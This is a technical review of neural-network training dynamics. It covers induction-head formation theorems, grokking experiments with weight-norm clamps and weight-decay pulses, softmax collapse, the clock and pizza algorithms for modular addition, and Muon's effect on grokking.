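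The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors together doesn't change how likely any list is, so it can't change the average gradient. The only square weight matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A similar argument for positions allows one more pattern, which links each label's position to its item's. Every block of weights is therefore a fixed pattern multiplied by an adjustable number. Weights that are all zero have this form, and each training step preserves it.

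In experiments, only 3 of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they make an induction head. When the researchers kept the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner. They then proved how long each of the three takes to pass ½, the point at which its component counts as formed. The proof assumes that only these three numbers can change, that all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair.

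| Component | Function | Time to form, for large N |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Predicts the label that the second head retrieved | proportional to N |
| Matching | Makes the second head attend to the label that follows the repeated item's earlier copy | proportional to N² |
| Previous-token attention | Makes the first head pass each item to its label's position | proportional to N², after matching |

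The components form in the reverse of the order the finished circuit uses them. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all the positions they can read, so the second head retrieves an average of the whole list, in which the right label has a share of order 1/N. Copying this average predicts better than giving no answer, so the output component gets a gradient of order 1/N and forms first.

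Matching can lower the loss only once the network uses what the second head retrieves and has some indication of which label belongs to which item. The untrained first head provides a weak indication, because its average at each label's position includes the item just before. That item's share of the average is of order 1/N, and the output signal is diluted by a similar amount, so the gradient for matching is of order 1/N². Learning to match is therefore the slow stage, and it determines the total waiting time. Once matching has formed, clearer information about the preceding item immediately improves the answer, so previous-token attention gets a strong gradient and forms quickly.

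For long lists, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the circuit takes to form. The theorem also suggests why smeared keys made the phase change happen earlier in Olsson and colleagues' experiment. Smeared keys give the matching step a clear signal about the preceding token, while an ordinary network starts with only a faint one. Experiments that clamp parts of the circuit during training can test such dependencies directly.

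### Competing circuits in larger attention models

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extend the symmetry argument to transformers with any number of attention layers and heads. The network's task is to predict the next token from a list of short blocks. Versions of the task include ordinary induction, matching on several preceding tokens, and chains of two or more lookups. They prove that if the weights start as a combination of certain elementary actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the token that head 1 retrieved", the weights remain such a combination during training. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe the combination.

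The proof again needs exact average gradients and interchangeable tokens. It also fixes the weights that determine what each head copies, so only the attention patterns and the final output can change. Random starting weights aren't a combination of elementary actions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In experiments, training brought such weights closer to this form, but the researchers haven't proved that it always does.

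The framework can describe competition between an induction head and memorisation. Suppose common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can memorise, while rare tokens never appear in more than one list. The share of rare queries is f_r, and f_v is the share of common queries whose answer differs from the usual partner. Once the network has memorised the partners, the induction head gets almost no gradient from queries that memorisation already answers. Musat and colleagues prove that its gradient shrinks to approximately this fraction of its former size:

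f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

If both shares are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. They also prove that repeating the relevant pair b times in the list multiplies the gradient by about b, as long as the list is much longer than b. These results link properties of the data to the growth of a circuit, but they compare gradients at the same weights and don't give a formation time.

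Initialisation can determine which of several induction circuits forms. A three-layer network with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In experiments, Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of two matching components, one used by the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the other by the circuit in layers 2 and 3, and recorded which circuit formed. They have no theorem that predicts the outcome.

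The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parts started out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a strong start for both matching components, including the one that belongs to its rival. The researchers suggest that this is because the circuits interact. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 share a previous-token head, so they help each other, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. A strong start for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 may suppress the one in layers 1 and 3 and leave room for the one in layers 1 and 2. This fits the sharp boundaries the researchers found between competing circuits and the gradual boundary between cooperating ones.

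### Assumptions and real training runs

The theorems simplify different parts of the training recipe:

| Source | Weight decay | Training method | Initial weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | Approaches zero | Gradient flow | Any that lead to a suitable minimum | Any that give a smooth loss and bounded weights |
| Lyu and colleagues | Approaches zero | Gradient flow | Very large, with zero output | Two classes, or regression |
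| Morwani and colleagues | Approaches zero, with a special norm | None: describes the best network | None | All possible sums |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | None | Exact average gradients | Zero | Random item–label pairs |
| Musat and colleagues | None | Exact average gradients | A combination of elementary actions | Lists of blocks with interchangeable tokens |

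The theorems on weak weight decay assume that the network fits its training data much faster than decay makes the weights drift. The main run of Nanda and colleagues doesn't meet this assumption. Weight decay there has a time scale of 1,000 steps, and the network took about 1,400 steps to memorise its training data, so decay was already reshaping the weights during memorisation. Test accuracy jumped only after about 10,000 steps, and the time scale of weight decay alone doesn't explain such a long delay.

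The N² law for the timing of induction heads may not hold under Adam. It follows from the gradient for matching being very small, of order 1/N², but Adam rescales gradients, so a small gradient need not mean slow learning. With exact gradients, this would remove much of the predicted slowdown. If the gradients came from random batches, the wait would also depend on how large the signal is compared with the noise. The components might still form in the same order, since matching is useless before the output component exists, but the proof doesn't establish this for Adam.

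Random initialisation affects both which circuit forms and when. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues can't explain why different seeds produce different key frequencies, because its best network uses every frequency.

Natural text also differs from the lists in the proofs, which may explain why longer contexts reduced the number of training steps in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments but increase training time in the N² theorem. In the theorem's task, only the final prediction counts towards the loss, and each extra pair is a distraction. A language model learns from its prediction at every position, and longer text usually contains more repeated phrases. Additional context can therefore give a language model more examples of induction as well as more distractions, whereas in the theorem's task it adds only distractions.

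## Changing weight decay or weight norm during training

Comparing a network trained with weight decay λ = 1 to one trained with λ = 0.3 can show that weight decay matters, but not when during training it matters, because the two runs differ from the first step. They memorise at different speeds, reach different norms and may favour different key frequencies long before either generalises.

Researchers get stronger evidence by saving a run partway through and continuing it several times, changing one setting in each continuation, or branch. The saved state includes the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random-number generator. The branches have identical histories, so any later difference comes from the change or from rounding. Rounding alone changed the final set of frequencies in 575-lab's runs, so a single pair of branches can mislead. A good study uses many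 branches and checks whether larger changes have larger effects.

### The norm at which networks generalise

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first measured ordinary training runs. Their main network turns two numbers into embeddings, passes them through an MLP with one hidden layer and outputs a score for each possible sum. They trained it on addition modulo 59 and counted it as grokked once test accuracy reached 90%.

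The weight norm rose during memorisation and then fell, and the network grokked as it fell, at a norm of about 55. The norm at grokking hardly changed (54.8 to 56.4) when the training set varied from 30% to 65% of all sums. With weight decay λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. However, that norm fell from 63 at λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3, and it rose with the modulus.

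This regularity suggests that the norm has to reach a threshold, W_c, before the network can generalise. But the same pattern would appear without a threshold if weight decay determined both how fast the norm fell and how fast the circuit grew. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had to control the norm directly.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues let each network memorise its training data and then clamped its norm. After every step, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor that returned the norm to ρ × W_c, where ρ is a chosen multiple. Runs with different ρ shared the same initial weights, data and training path up to the clamp. These are the median numbers of steps to grok over 16 seeds:

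| Held norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × W_c | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 × W_c | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × W_c | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × W_c | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

If W_c were a threshold, networks held above it would never generalise. They did generalise, but later. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the time T follows an exponential law:

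T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Raising the norm by 10% of W_c therefore multiplies the wait by e^0.75, or about 2.1. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 should multiply it by e^2.25, or about 9.5, and the measured increase at η = 0.001 is 9.0 times. The paper's headline increase of about 19 times is for the wider range from 0.85 to 1.30, where the formula would give 29, so the growth slows at the top of the range. In a denser series of runs, the exponential growth ends at about ρ = 1.25.

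The same α fits four moduli from 41 to 71, although the separate estimates drift down from 7.9 to 7.1. At modulus 41 and ρ = 1.30, the wait was 39,000 steps, but the law predicted 100,000. The law therefore describes a narrow band around W_c and is of little use for networks with, for example, twice that norm. Very low norms cause a different problem. At modulus 31 and ρ = 0.85, the network memorised its training data but did not grok within the run.

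In an earlier version of the experiment, Truong and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 steps. None of the networks at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by then, and the researchers concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. When they trained for 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 seeds grokked at every learning rate.

Two controls help to rule out side effects of the clamp. Networks clamped at ρ = 1 grokked at about the same time as unclamped ones, so the repeated rescaling doesn't cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once changed the median grokking time by a factor of just 1.2 across ρ from 0.70 to 1.30, because the norm soon returned to its usual path and has to stay high to have a large effect.

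The clamp also cancels weight decay almost exactly, because decay multiplies every weight by the same factor and the rescaling reverses this. The clamped networks therefore generalised with no net shrinkage, by changing the relative sizes of their weights. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency argument. At a fixed norm, a network that already fits its training data can still lower its loss by producing larger logits, which favours the more efficient circuit.

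Larger logits might similarly explain the delay. The network has three weight matrices in sequence, so raising the norm by 35% makes its logits roughly 2.5 times as large. The training loss is then already closer to zero, so a better circuit can reduce it less. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by multiplying a network's output by a constant, which also enlarges the logits. But Adam partly compensates for small gradients, and Truong and colleagues don't derive the value of α, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

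They argue that the delay is more than an effect of weak regularisation, because no strength of weight decay leaves an unclamped network at the high norms, 63 to 71, where generalisation is slow. But their comparison used only weight decay strengths (λ) of 1 or more, and they report elsewhere that networks with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, so weaker decay can reach at least the bottom of that range. The result still shows that a high norm delays generalisation, but it doesn't show that the clamp produces states that weight decay can't.

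### Layer normalisation

Most transformers include layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the vectors inside the network to a standard size. Weights that act before this rescaling can all double without changing the network's answers, so the total weight norm is a poor guide to the network's behaviour.

Truong and colleagues tested a one-layer attention model with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as they changed the amount of data or the learning rate. Only the norm of the unembedding matrix, which acts after the last normalisation and sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Clamping this norm above its usual value delayed grokking by a factor of at most about two, and clamping the norm of an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

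Without LayerNorm, the wait again followed an exponential law, but a steeper one. The median wait was 718 steps at ρ = 0.85, 6,608 at ρ = 1.00 and 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, which gives α ≈ 15.5. Raising ρ by 0.1 therefore multiplies the wait by 4.7. The modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues has no normalisation, so its timing should also depend on its total norm. Language models usually have normalisation, so we can't assume that the law applies to them.

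The results also depend on the task. On sparse parity, weight decay again set the norm at grokking and the learning rate barely affected it, but here the norm also varied with the amount of data. Clamping the norm at a high value had the same effect as using weaker decay. Truong and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that sparse parity has general solutions at many norms, while modular addition has nearly one solution, with a particular scale.

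### Brief pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, changed weight decay for 500 epochs and then restored it, whereas a clamp changes the network for the rest of the run. They started these temporary changes every 25 epochs, from the point where the network fitted its training data until 1,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%. From each starting point they trained ten branches, raising or lowering weight decay (λ) by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25.

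| Task | Usual λ | Original runs | Pulse starts | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching: are two numbers both odd or both even? | 5.0 | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity: is the number of 1s among 3 of 50 bits odd? | 1.5 | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | 2.0 | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

The pulses were mild. In parity matching, the largest changed λ by only 5%, but many of them affected when the network generalised thousands of epochs later.

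In one parity-matching run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Before about epoch 5,000, brief pulses of higher or lower weight decay made it generalise earlier or later with no consistent pattern. A stronger pulse could have a smaller effect than a weaker one, or the opposite effect. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, more decay led to earlier generalisation and less decay to later generalisation, and larger changes in decay caused larger shifts. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared. Across the 30 parity-matching runs, the shift became almost proportional to the size of the change in decay towards the end of the plateau. Responses in the other two tasks also changed from disordered to ordered.

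The early disorder suggests that the training path was still sensitive to small disturbances of any kind. To find out whether pulses also changed which solution a network reached, Lin and Wang measured loss barriers. They took the original run and a branch when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and mixed their weights in 51 proportions. If two networks work in incompatible ways, mixing their weights usually raises the test loss. The barrier is the height of that rise.

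Early pulses in weight decay often led to solutions separated from the original by a high barrier. With later pulses, the barrier fell towards zero, but the ordered effect on timing remained. So late changes in decay mainly affected when the network generalised, while early ones could also affect which solution it found. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the timing effects became ordered, so the two changes don't always happen together.

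A low barrier shows that the two networks are compatible enough to mix, but comparing their key frequencies would show more directly whether they use the same circuit. Later branches also have less time to drift from the original. To address this, Lin and Wang compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three parity-matching runs and followed the resulting branches for several thousand epochs. Branches from the earlier pulses moved in visibly different directions, while those from the later pulses largely followed the original path.

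The researchers also selected unusual runs for two of the tasks. For parity matching, they screened 1,000 runs for a long plateau and a sharp rise, found 105 and used the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs qualified. They did no screening for modular addition, where the results were particularly consistent between seeds, so selection can't explain the pattern there.

Parity matching also shows a limit of progress measures. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to this task, but in four runs it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. The ordered response to pulses appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, so the network's sensitivity to decay had changed long before either loss began to fall.

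### A steady norm during the plateau

In the parity-matching runs, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value over the plateau, and its small changes were almost uncorrelated with the growing order in the pulse effects. Changes in the norm therefore don't explain why the network's response to decay changed. In the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly late in training.

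This is compatible with the clamp experiment, because Truong and colleagues compared networks held at different norms, while Lin and Wang measured how one network's response to decay changed during training. The clamped networks also generalised at a constant norm, so both experiments show that a network can make progress while its norm stays the same.

The 4% figure applies to the original runs, not to the branches, where the pulses would have temporarily changed the norm. The clamp result suggests that such temporary changes have small effects, but that a lasting 4% difference would not be negligible. At α = 7.5, holding the norm 4% higher would lengthen the wait by about 35%. However, that α comes from modular addition and may not apply to parity matching.

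Lin and Wang see their results as consistent with the slow drift that Boursier and colleagues proved for weak decay. But the parity-matching runs don't meet that theorem's conditions, because decay at λ = 5 acts over about 200 steps, which is shorter than the 375 epochs the example run took to fit its data. The runs' near-constant norm also differs from the steady decrease in the theorem.

The effect also occurs with an L1 penalty in place of weight decay. In a network trained this way on addition modulo 97, temporarily strengthening the penalty brought generalisation forward, and temporarily weakening the penalty delayed it. Larger changes to the penalty consistently had larger effects only close to generalisation. The test-loss barriers were near zero through most of the plateau.

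### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' original grokking run had no weight decay. Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of what they call slingshots. These are repeated cycles in which the last layer's norm grows quickly and training then briefly becomes unstable.

Later work traced both the slingshots and many failures to grok to rounding. Computers commonly store a network's numbers in float32, a format precise to about seven decimal digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the right answer's logit leads the others by about 16, the other answers' contributions to the softmax fall below this threshold relative to the right answer's. The computer then assigns the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly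 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. The gradient for the right answer disappears, and learning can stop before the network has found a general method.

The researchers trained networks without weight decay on arithmetic modulo 113 and measured how many examples had collapsed. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. The more precise float64 format delayed collapse and let test accuracy rise further. When the networks were trained on 40% of the sums, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even in float64. The researchers then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a slower-growing function called StableMax. With this change, the same kind of network grokked without weight decay, and its weight norm rose substantially.

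Nanda and colleagues found that no Fourier circuit formed at λ = 0. Weight decay may have been necessary partly because it kept the logits small enough for floating-point arithmetic to work. Prieto and colleagues used a similar one-layer transformer but trained it on more of the sums, so their result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it for the original run.

They also explain why logits grow so large. In many networks, scaling up all the weights enlarges the logits without changing any answer, and after memorisation the gradient points largely in that direction. For the output layer, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the weights reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same line.

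To test this, the researchers built an optimiser called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient − its component along the weights)

On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with the SGD version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first memorising the training data. Each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem the weight norm can't fall.

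The clamp and ⊥Grad both stop a network from lowering its loss by enlarging all its weights. ⊥Grad acts from the first step, so it also prevents the usual rise in norm during memorisation. Its speed might come partly from keeping the norm low, which would agree with the clamp result, or from leaving only useful directions in the gradient, as Prieto and colleagues argue. Running ⊥Grad from several starting norms would help distinguish these explanations.

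Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, show how the same rounding error produces slingshots. Normally, the gradients for all the possible answers add up to zero. After softmax collapse, the right answer's gradient is exactly zero but the others are still slightly positive, so each step shifts the average of the output weights. This shift changes the inputs to the output layer, which strengthens the shift, and both grow exponentially. Eventually the right answer's lead shrinks on some example, and its gradient suddenly becomes nonzero again. Adam has adapted to tiny gradients by then, so it takes a step about 50 times as large as the one before, and the loss jumps.

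Computing only the logits and loss in float64 removed the spikes, which is strong evidence that rounding causes them. In the modular-division runs of Liu and colleagues, each spike coincided with a step up in test accuracy. This agrees with the earlier observation about slingshots and grokking, but the timing alone doesn't show how a spike would improve the network's method. Numerical precision is still a training choice that can affect whether a network generalises.

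### Is the norm the cause?

Truong and colleagues summarise several other objections to treating the norm as the cause of grokking. Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews outside the expected range of norms, including in runs without weight decay whose norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse weights (mostly zero) or low-rank weights (combining only a few simple patterns), and the norm often grew as the network generalised. Minegishi and colleagues found sparse subnetworks that generalised faster than full networks with the same norm.

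These results show that not every network has to reach a low norm before it generalises, but a higher norm could still slow some networks down. Truong and colleagues claim only that it has this slowing effect, and only in networks where the weight norm sets the scale of the outputs. They expect the norm to matter less with normalisation, with penalties that favour properties other than a low norm, and on tasks that have general solutions at many norms.

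That reply works less well for the StableMax experiment. The experiment trained an MLP without normalisation on modular addition, a setting where the norm should control when grokking happens, yet the network grokked while its norm rose. The results are compatible, because the clamp law allows grokking at any norm. But StableMax also weakens the link between large logits and a vanishing loss. If that link causes the delay, the delay should depend much less on the norm with StableMax, which could be tested by repeating the clamp experiment with it.

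Lyle and colleagues, in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer a different explanation based on the effective learning rate, which is the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. A larger norm makes the same step relatively smaller, so a high-norm network might learn more slowly. In the clamp results, moving from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15 makes each step about 26% smaller relative to the weights, which a 35% higher learning rate would offset. Yet at ρ = 1.15, raising the learning rate eightfold only cut the wait from 13,426 steps to 8,007, still far longer than the 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85. The relative step size therefore can't explain most of the delay in this network.

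In their own reply, Truong and colleagues compare a 19-fold effect of the norm with a roughly twofold effect of the learning rate. This argument is weaker because it depends on the ranges they chose, and at ρ = 1.00 the learning rate changed the wait by a factor of 3.2. With LayerNorm, the effective learning rate may well matter more, since rescaling the weights before a normalisation step has little other effect.

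To reconcile their efficiency theory with grokking that occurs without weight decay, Varma and colleagues suggest that the speed of the shift to the generalising circuit depends on weight decay plus gradient descent's own bias towards that circuit. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer with weaker decay but can still happen with none. They also note that most of their runs had no slingshots, so slingshots can't be the general cause. Prieto and colleagues' results fit the bias explanation, since they show that rounding can stop gradient descent before such a bias has had time to act. But unless someone measures the bias separately, the theory is compatible with almost any delay before grokking when there is no weight decay.

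### Experiments on the Fourier circuit itself

The clamp and pulse experiments changed the weights or the decay and measured when test accuracy rose. In Truong and colleagues' unclamped runs, the embedding became concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm was falling, but they say this shows only that the two changes coincided. A high norm might slow the growth of the Fourier circuit or the removal of memorised answers, and we can't tell which from test accuracy.

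The preprint *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* claimed that agreement between neurons on a shared frequency caused grokking, but its author withdrew the claim because the experiment changed weight decay and never manipulated the agreement itself. The replacement version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), explains why a signal that comes before grokking is weak evidence of a cause. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training data first, and memorisation preceded grokking by a wider average margin than the agreement did. The time at which neurons came to agree also correlated only weakly (0.18) with the time of grokking.

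The new version also shows that a circuit's apparent starting time depends on how researchers look for it. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 (3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6), so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents: 2 × 6 leaves 5, which is also the remainder of 3⁵. A network can therefore multiply with a Fourier method, but its waves are regular only when the numbers are listed by exponent. Sivasankar read the same activations in this order, in numerical order and in random orders. The exponent order revealed lasting structure before the others did in 59 of 60 networks. At modulus 113, though, even this order revealed it only at or after grokking in 7 of 20 networks.

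*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) offers another measurement, spectral entropy, that doesn't require choosing frequencies in advance. The paper reports an average correlation of −0.82 between entropy and Fourier structure before grokking, over five seeds. Entropy also fell in an MLP that didn't grok and had almost no Fourier structure, so a fall in entropy alone doesn't show that the Fourier circuit is forming.

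Nanda and colleagues ablated the Fourier circuit's key frequencies, which shows what a network's answers depend on at one moment, but they didn't continue training afterwards. To test whether the circuit affects when the network generalises, someone could delete the key frequencies from a checkpoint during the plateau, resume training and measure the delay. Repeating this with the weight norm clamped at several values would show whether a high norm slows the rebuilding of the circuit or only the removal of the memorised answers.

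## Training the same task with a different optimiser or architecture

Changing the optimiser or architecture could make the same circuit form at a different time, or it could produce a different circuit. Test accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes.

A change of speed affects only how soon the network generalises. A change of representation affects how it stores its inputs, such as which Fourier frequencies it uses. A change of algorithm affects the steps it uses to turn those stored inputs into an answer.

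Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many low points, so different optimisers can reach solutions with different properties. If there were only one low point, every working optimiser would reach it, and only the time taken would differ. In modular addition, though, the clearest evidence of a changed algorithm comes from changing the architecture rather than the optimiser.

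### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the Fourier method of adding angles the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method, which they call the pizza algorithm. Both methods start by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa. The pizza algorithm then works as follows:

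1. The network averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint between them.
2. It finds the line that runs through this midpoint and the centre of the circle, ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on.
3. It reads the answer from the direction of that line.

This works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the numbers 3 and 5 are at 154.3° and 257.1°, so their midpoint is at 205.7°. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum modulo 7, and their midpoint is at 25.7°, on the same line but the opposite side of the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

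The clock algorithm has to multiply a's values by b's, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer computes easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To get from the midpoint's angle t to the angle of the sum, 2t, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The score for each possible answer c is then approximately:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

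The pizza algorithm multiplies the midpoint's distance from the centre by the clock score. The distance is small when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, it is 0.62 at frequency 1 and 0.22 at frequency 2. With these two frequencies, the right answer leads by only 0.51, compared with 1.60 for the clock algorithm. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

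Two tests distinguish the algorithms. A pizza network uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing a's embedding should affect a logit in the same way as changing b's. The cosine similarity between these two effects was 99% in a network whose attention was fixed to be equal everywhere, but 33% in an ordinary transformer. In the second test, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts, and much less in the ordinary transformer.

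Zhong and colleagues then varied the architecture gradually, using a setting α called the attention rate:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Networks with a low α mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with a high α mostly learned the clock algorithm. The transition between them was sharp and came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, which still assigns a single number to each pair of positions. Some networks appeared to use the pizza algorithm for some circles and the clock algorithm for others.

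These results apply only to networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Among networks with perfect test accuracy, 34% of one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had such embeddings. The other embeddings included lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used similar methods.

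### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza circuits are two versions of one method. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders 3 and 10, respectively.

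A Fourier neuron provides similar information. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are six apart, so it helps identify the remainder modulo 6. With modulus 67, the pattern no longer repeats exactly, but the neuron still responds to groups of numbers spaced about six apart. Each frequency supports a different set of answers, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set.

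McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, for modulus 113, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large needs eight frequencies for the same guarantee.

They also found that architecture affects how many frequencies a network uses. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every frequency, as the largest-margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues predicts. Adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer greatly reduced the number. This may help explain why the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, which have trainable embeddings, used only a few frequencies.

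Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding from a comparison of hundreds of circuits that networks with uniform and trainable attention use the same algorithm and have geometrically equivalent representations. The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, since McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits compute their features differently. The claim of equivalent representations is stronger, and it has to account for Zhong and colleagues' measurements showing that the two circuits depend differently on a − b. This difference can affect accuracy. Removing all but one circle made the pizza network fail at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

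### How Muon changes each step

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole instead of as separate numbers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the language models trained with it.

Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which it maps to an output direction with a strength called a singular value. Suppose the update to a weight matrix has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. SGD changes the weight matrix 100 times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest. Muon orthogonalises the update, which means it sets all the singular values to about 1, so the weight matrix changes about equally along all three directions. Adam also evens out its updates, but for each weight separately, without using the matrix's directions.

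With momentum, which is a running total that gradually forgets old gradients, the update is:

momentum = μ × old momentum + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × γ × (momentum with its singular values set to about 1)

Here μ sets how slowly past gradients fade from the total, and γ is a scaling factor that depends only on the matrix's shape. Finding the singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with about five rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations.

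### Which part of Muon speeds up grokking

Tveit and colleagues reported in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) that networks generalise sooner with Muon than with AdamW. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon is responsible. He trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the sums modulo 97, with orthogonalisation and the scaling factor switched on or off separately. These are the averages over five seeds at a learning rate of 0.001:

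| Optimiser | First step at 95% test accuracy | Step after which accuracy stayed at 95% or above | Largest singular value at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for the speed-up on this task. Without the scaling factor, the network needed 26% fewer steps than with AdamW. Its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weights, was also less than half as large when it generalised.

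The advantage over AdamW depends on the task. On multiplication, full Muon and orthogonalisation alone were both faster than AdamW. On subtraction, AdamW took 5,850 steps, orthogonalisation alone took 6,230, and full Muon took 8,925 and failed in one of five runs. Wang writes that both orthogonalisation-only versions were faster than AdamW on subtraction, but in his figures only the version with a single Newton–Schulz iteration was faster.

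The networks also seem to represent numbers differently. Wang measured how concentrated the embedding's Fourier content was and found 0.085 with AdamW, 0.022 with full Muon and 0.025 with orthogonalisation alone. If he used the standard measure, which sums the squared share of each frequency, an even spread over the 48 possible frequencies would score 0.021. The full Muon embedding would then be spread almost evenly over all 48, while AdamW's score would match an even spread over about 12.

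Wang concludes that Muon reaches a different solution, but the evidence is limited. AdamW trained the embedding in every version, and Muon trained only the matrices between the embedding and the output. A random embedding also has a nearly uniform spectrum. To check that Muon's embedding had changed during training, Wang divided the size of the change by the embedding's initial size and got about 1.0 for every optimiser. But an embedding that weight decay had shrunk almost to zero would give the same result.

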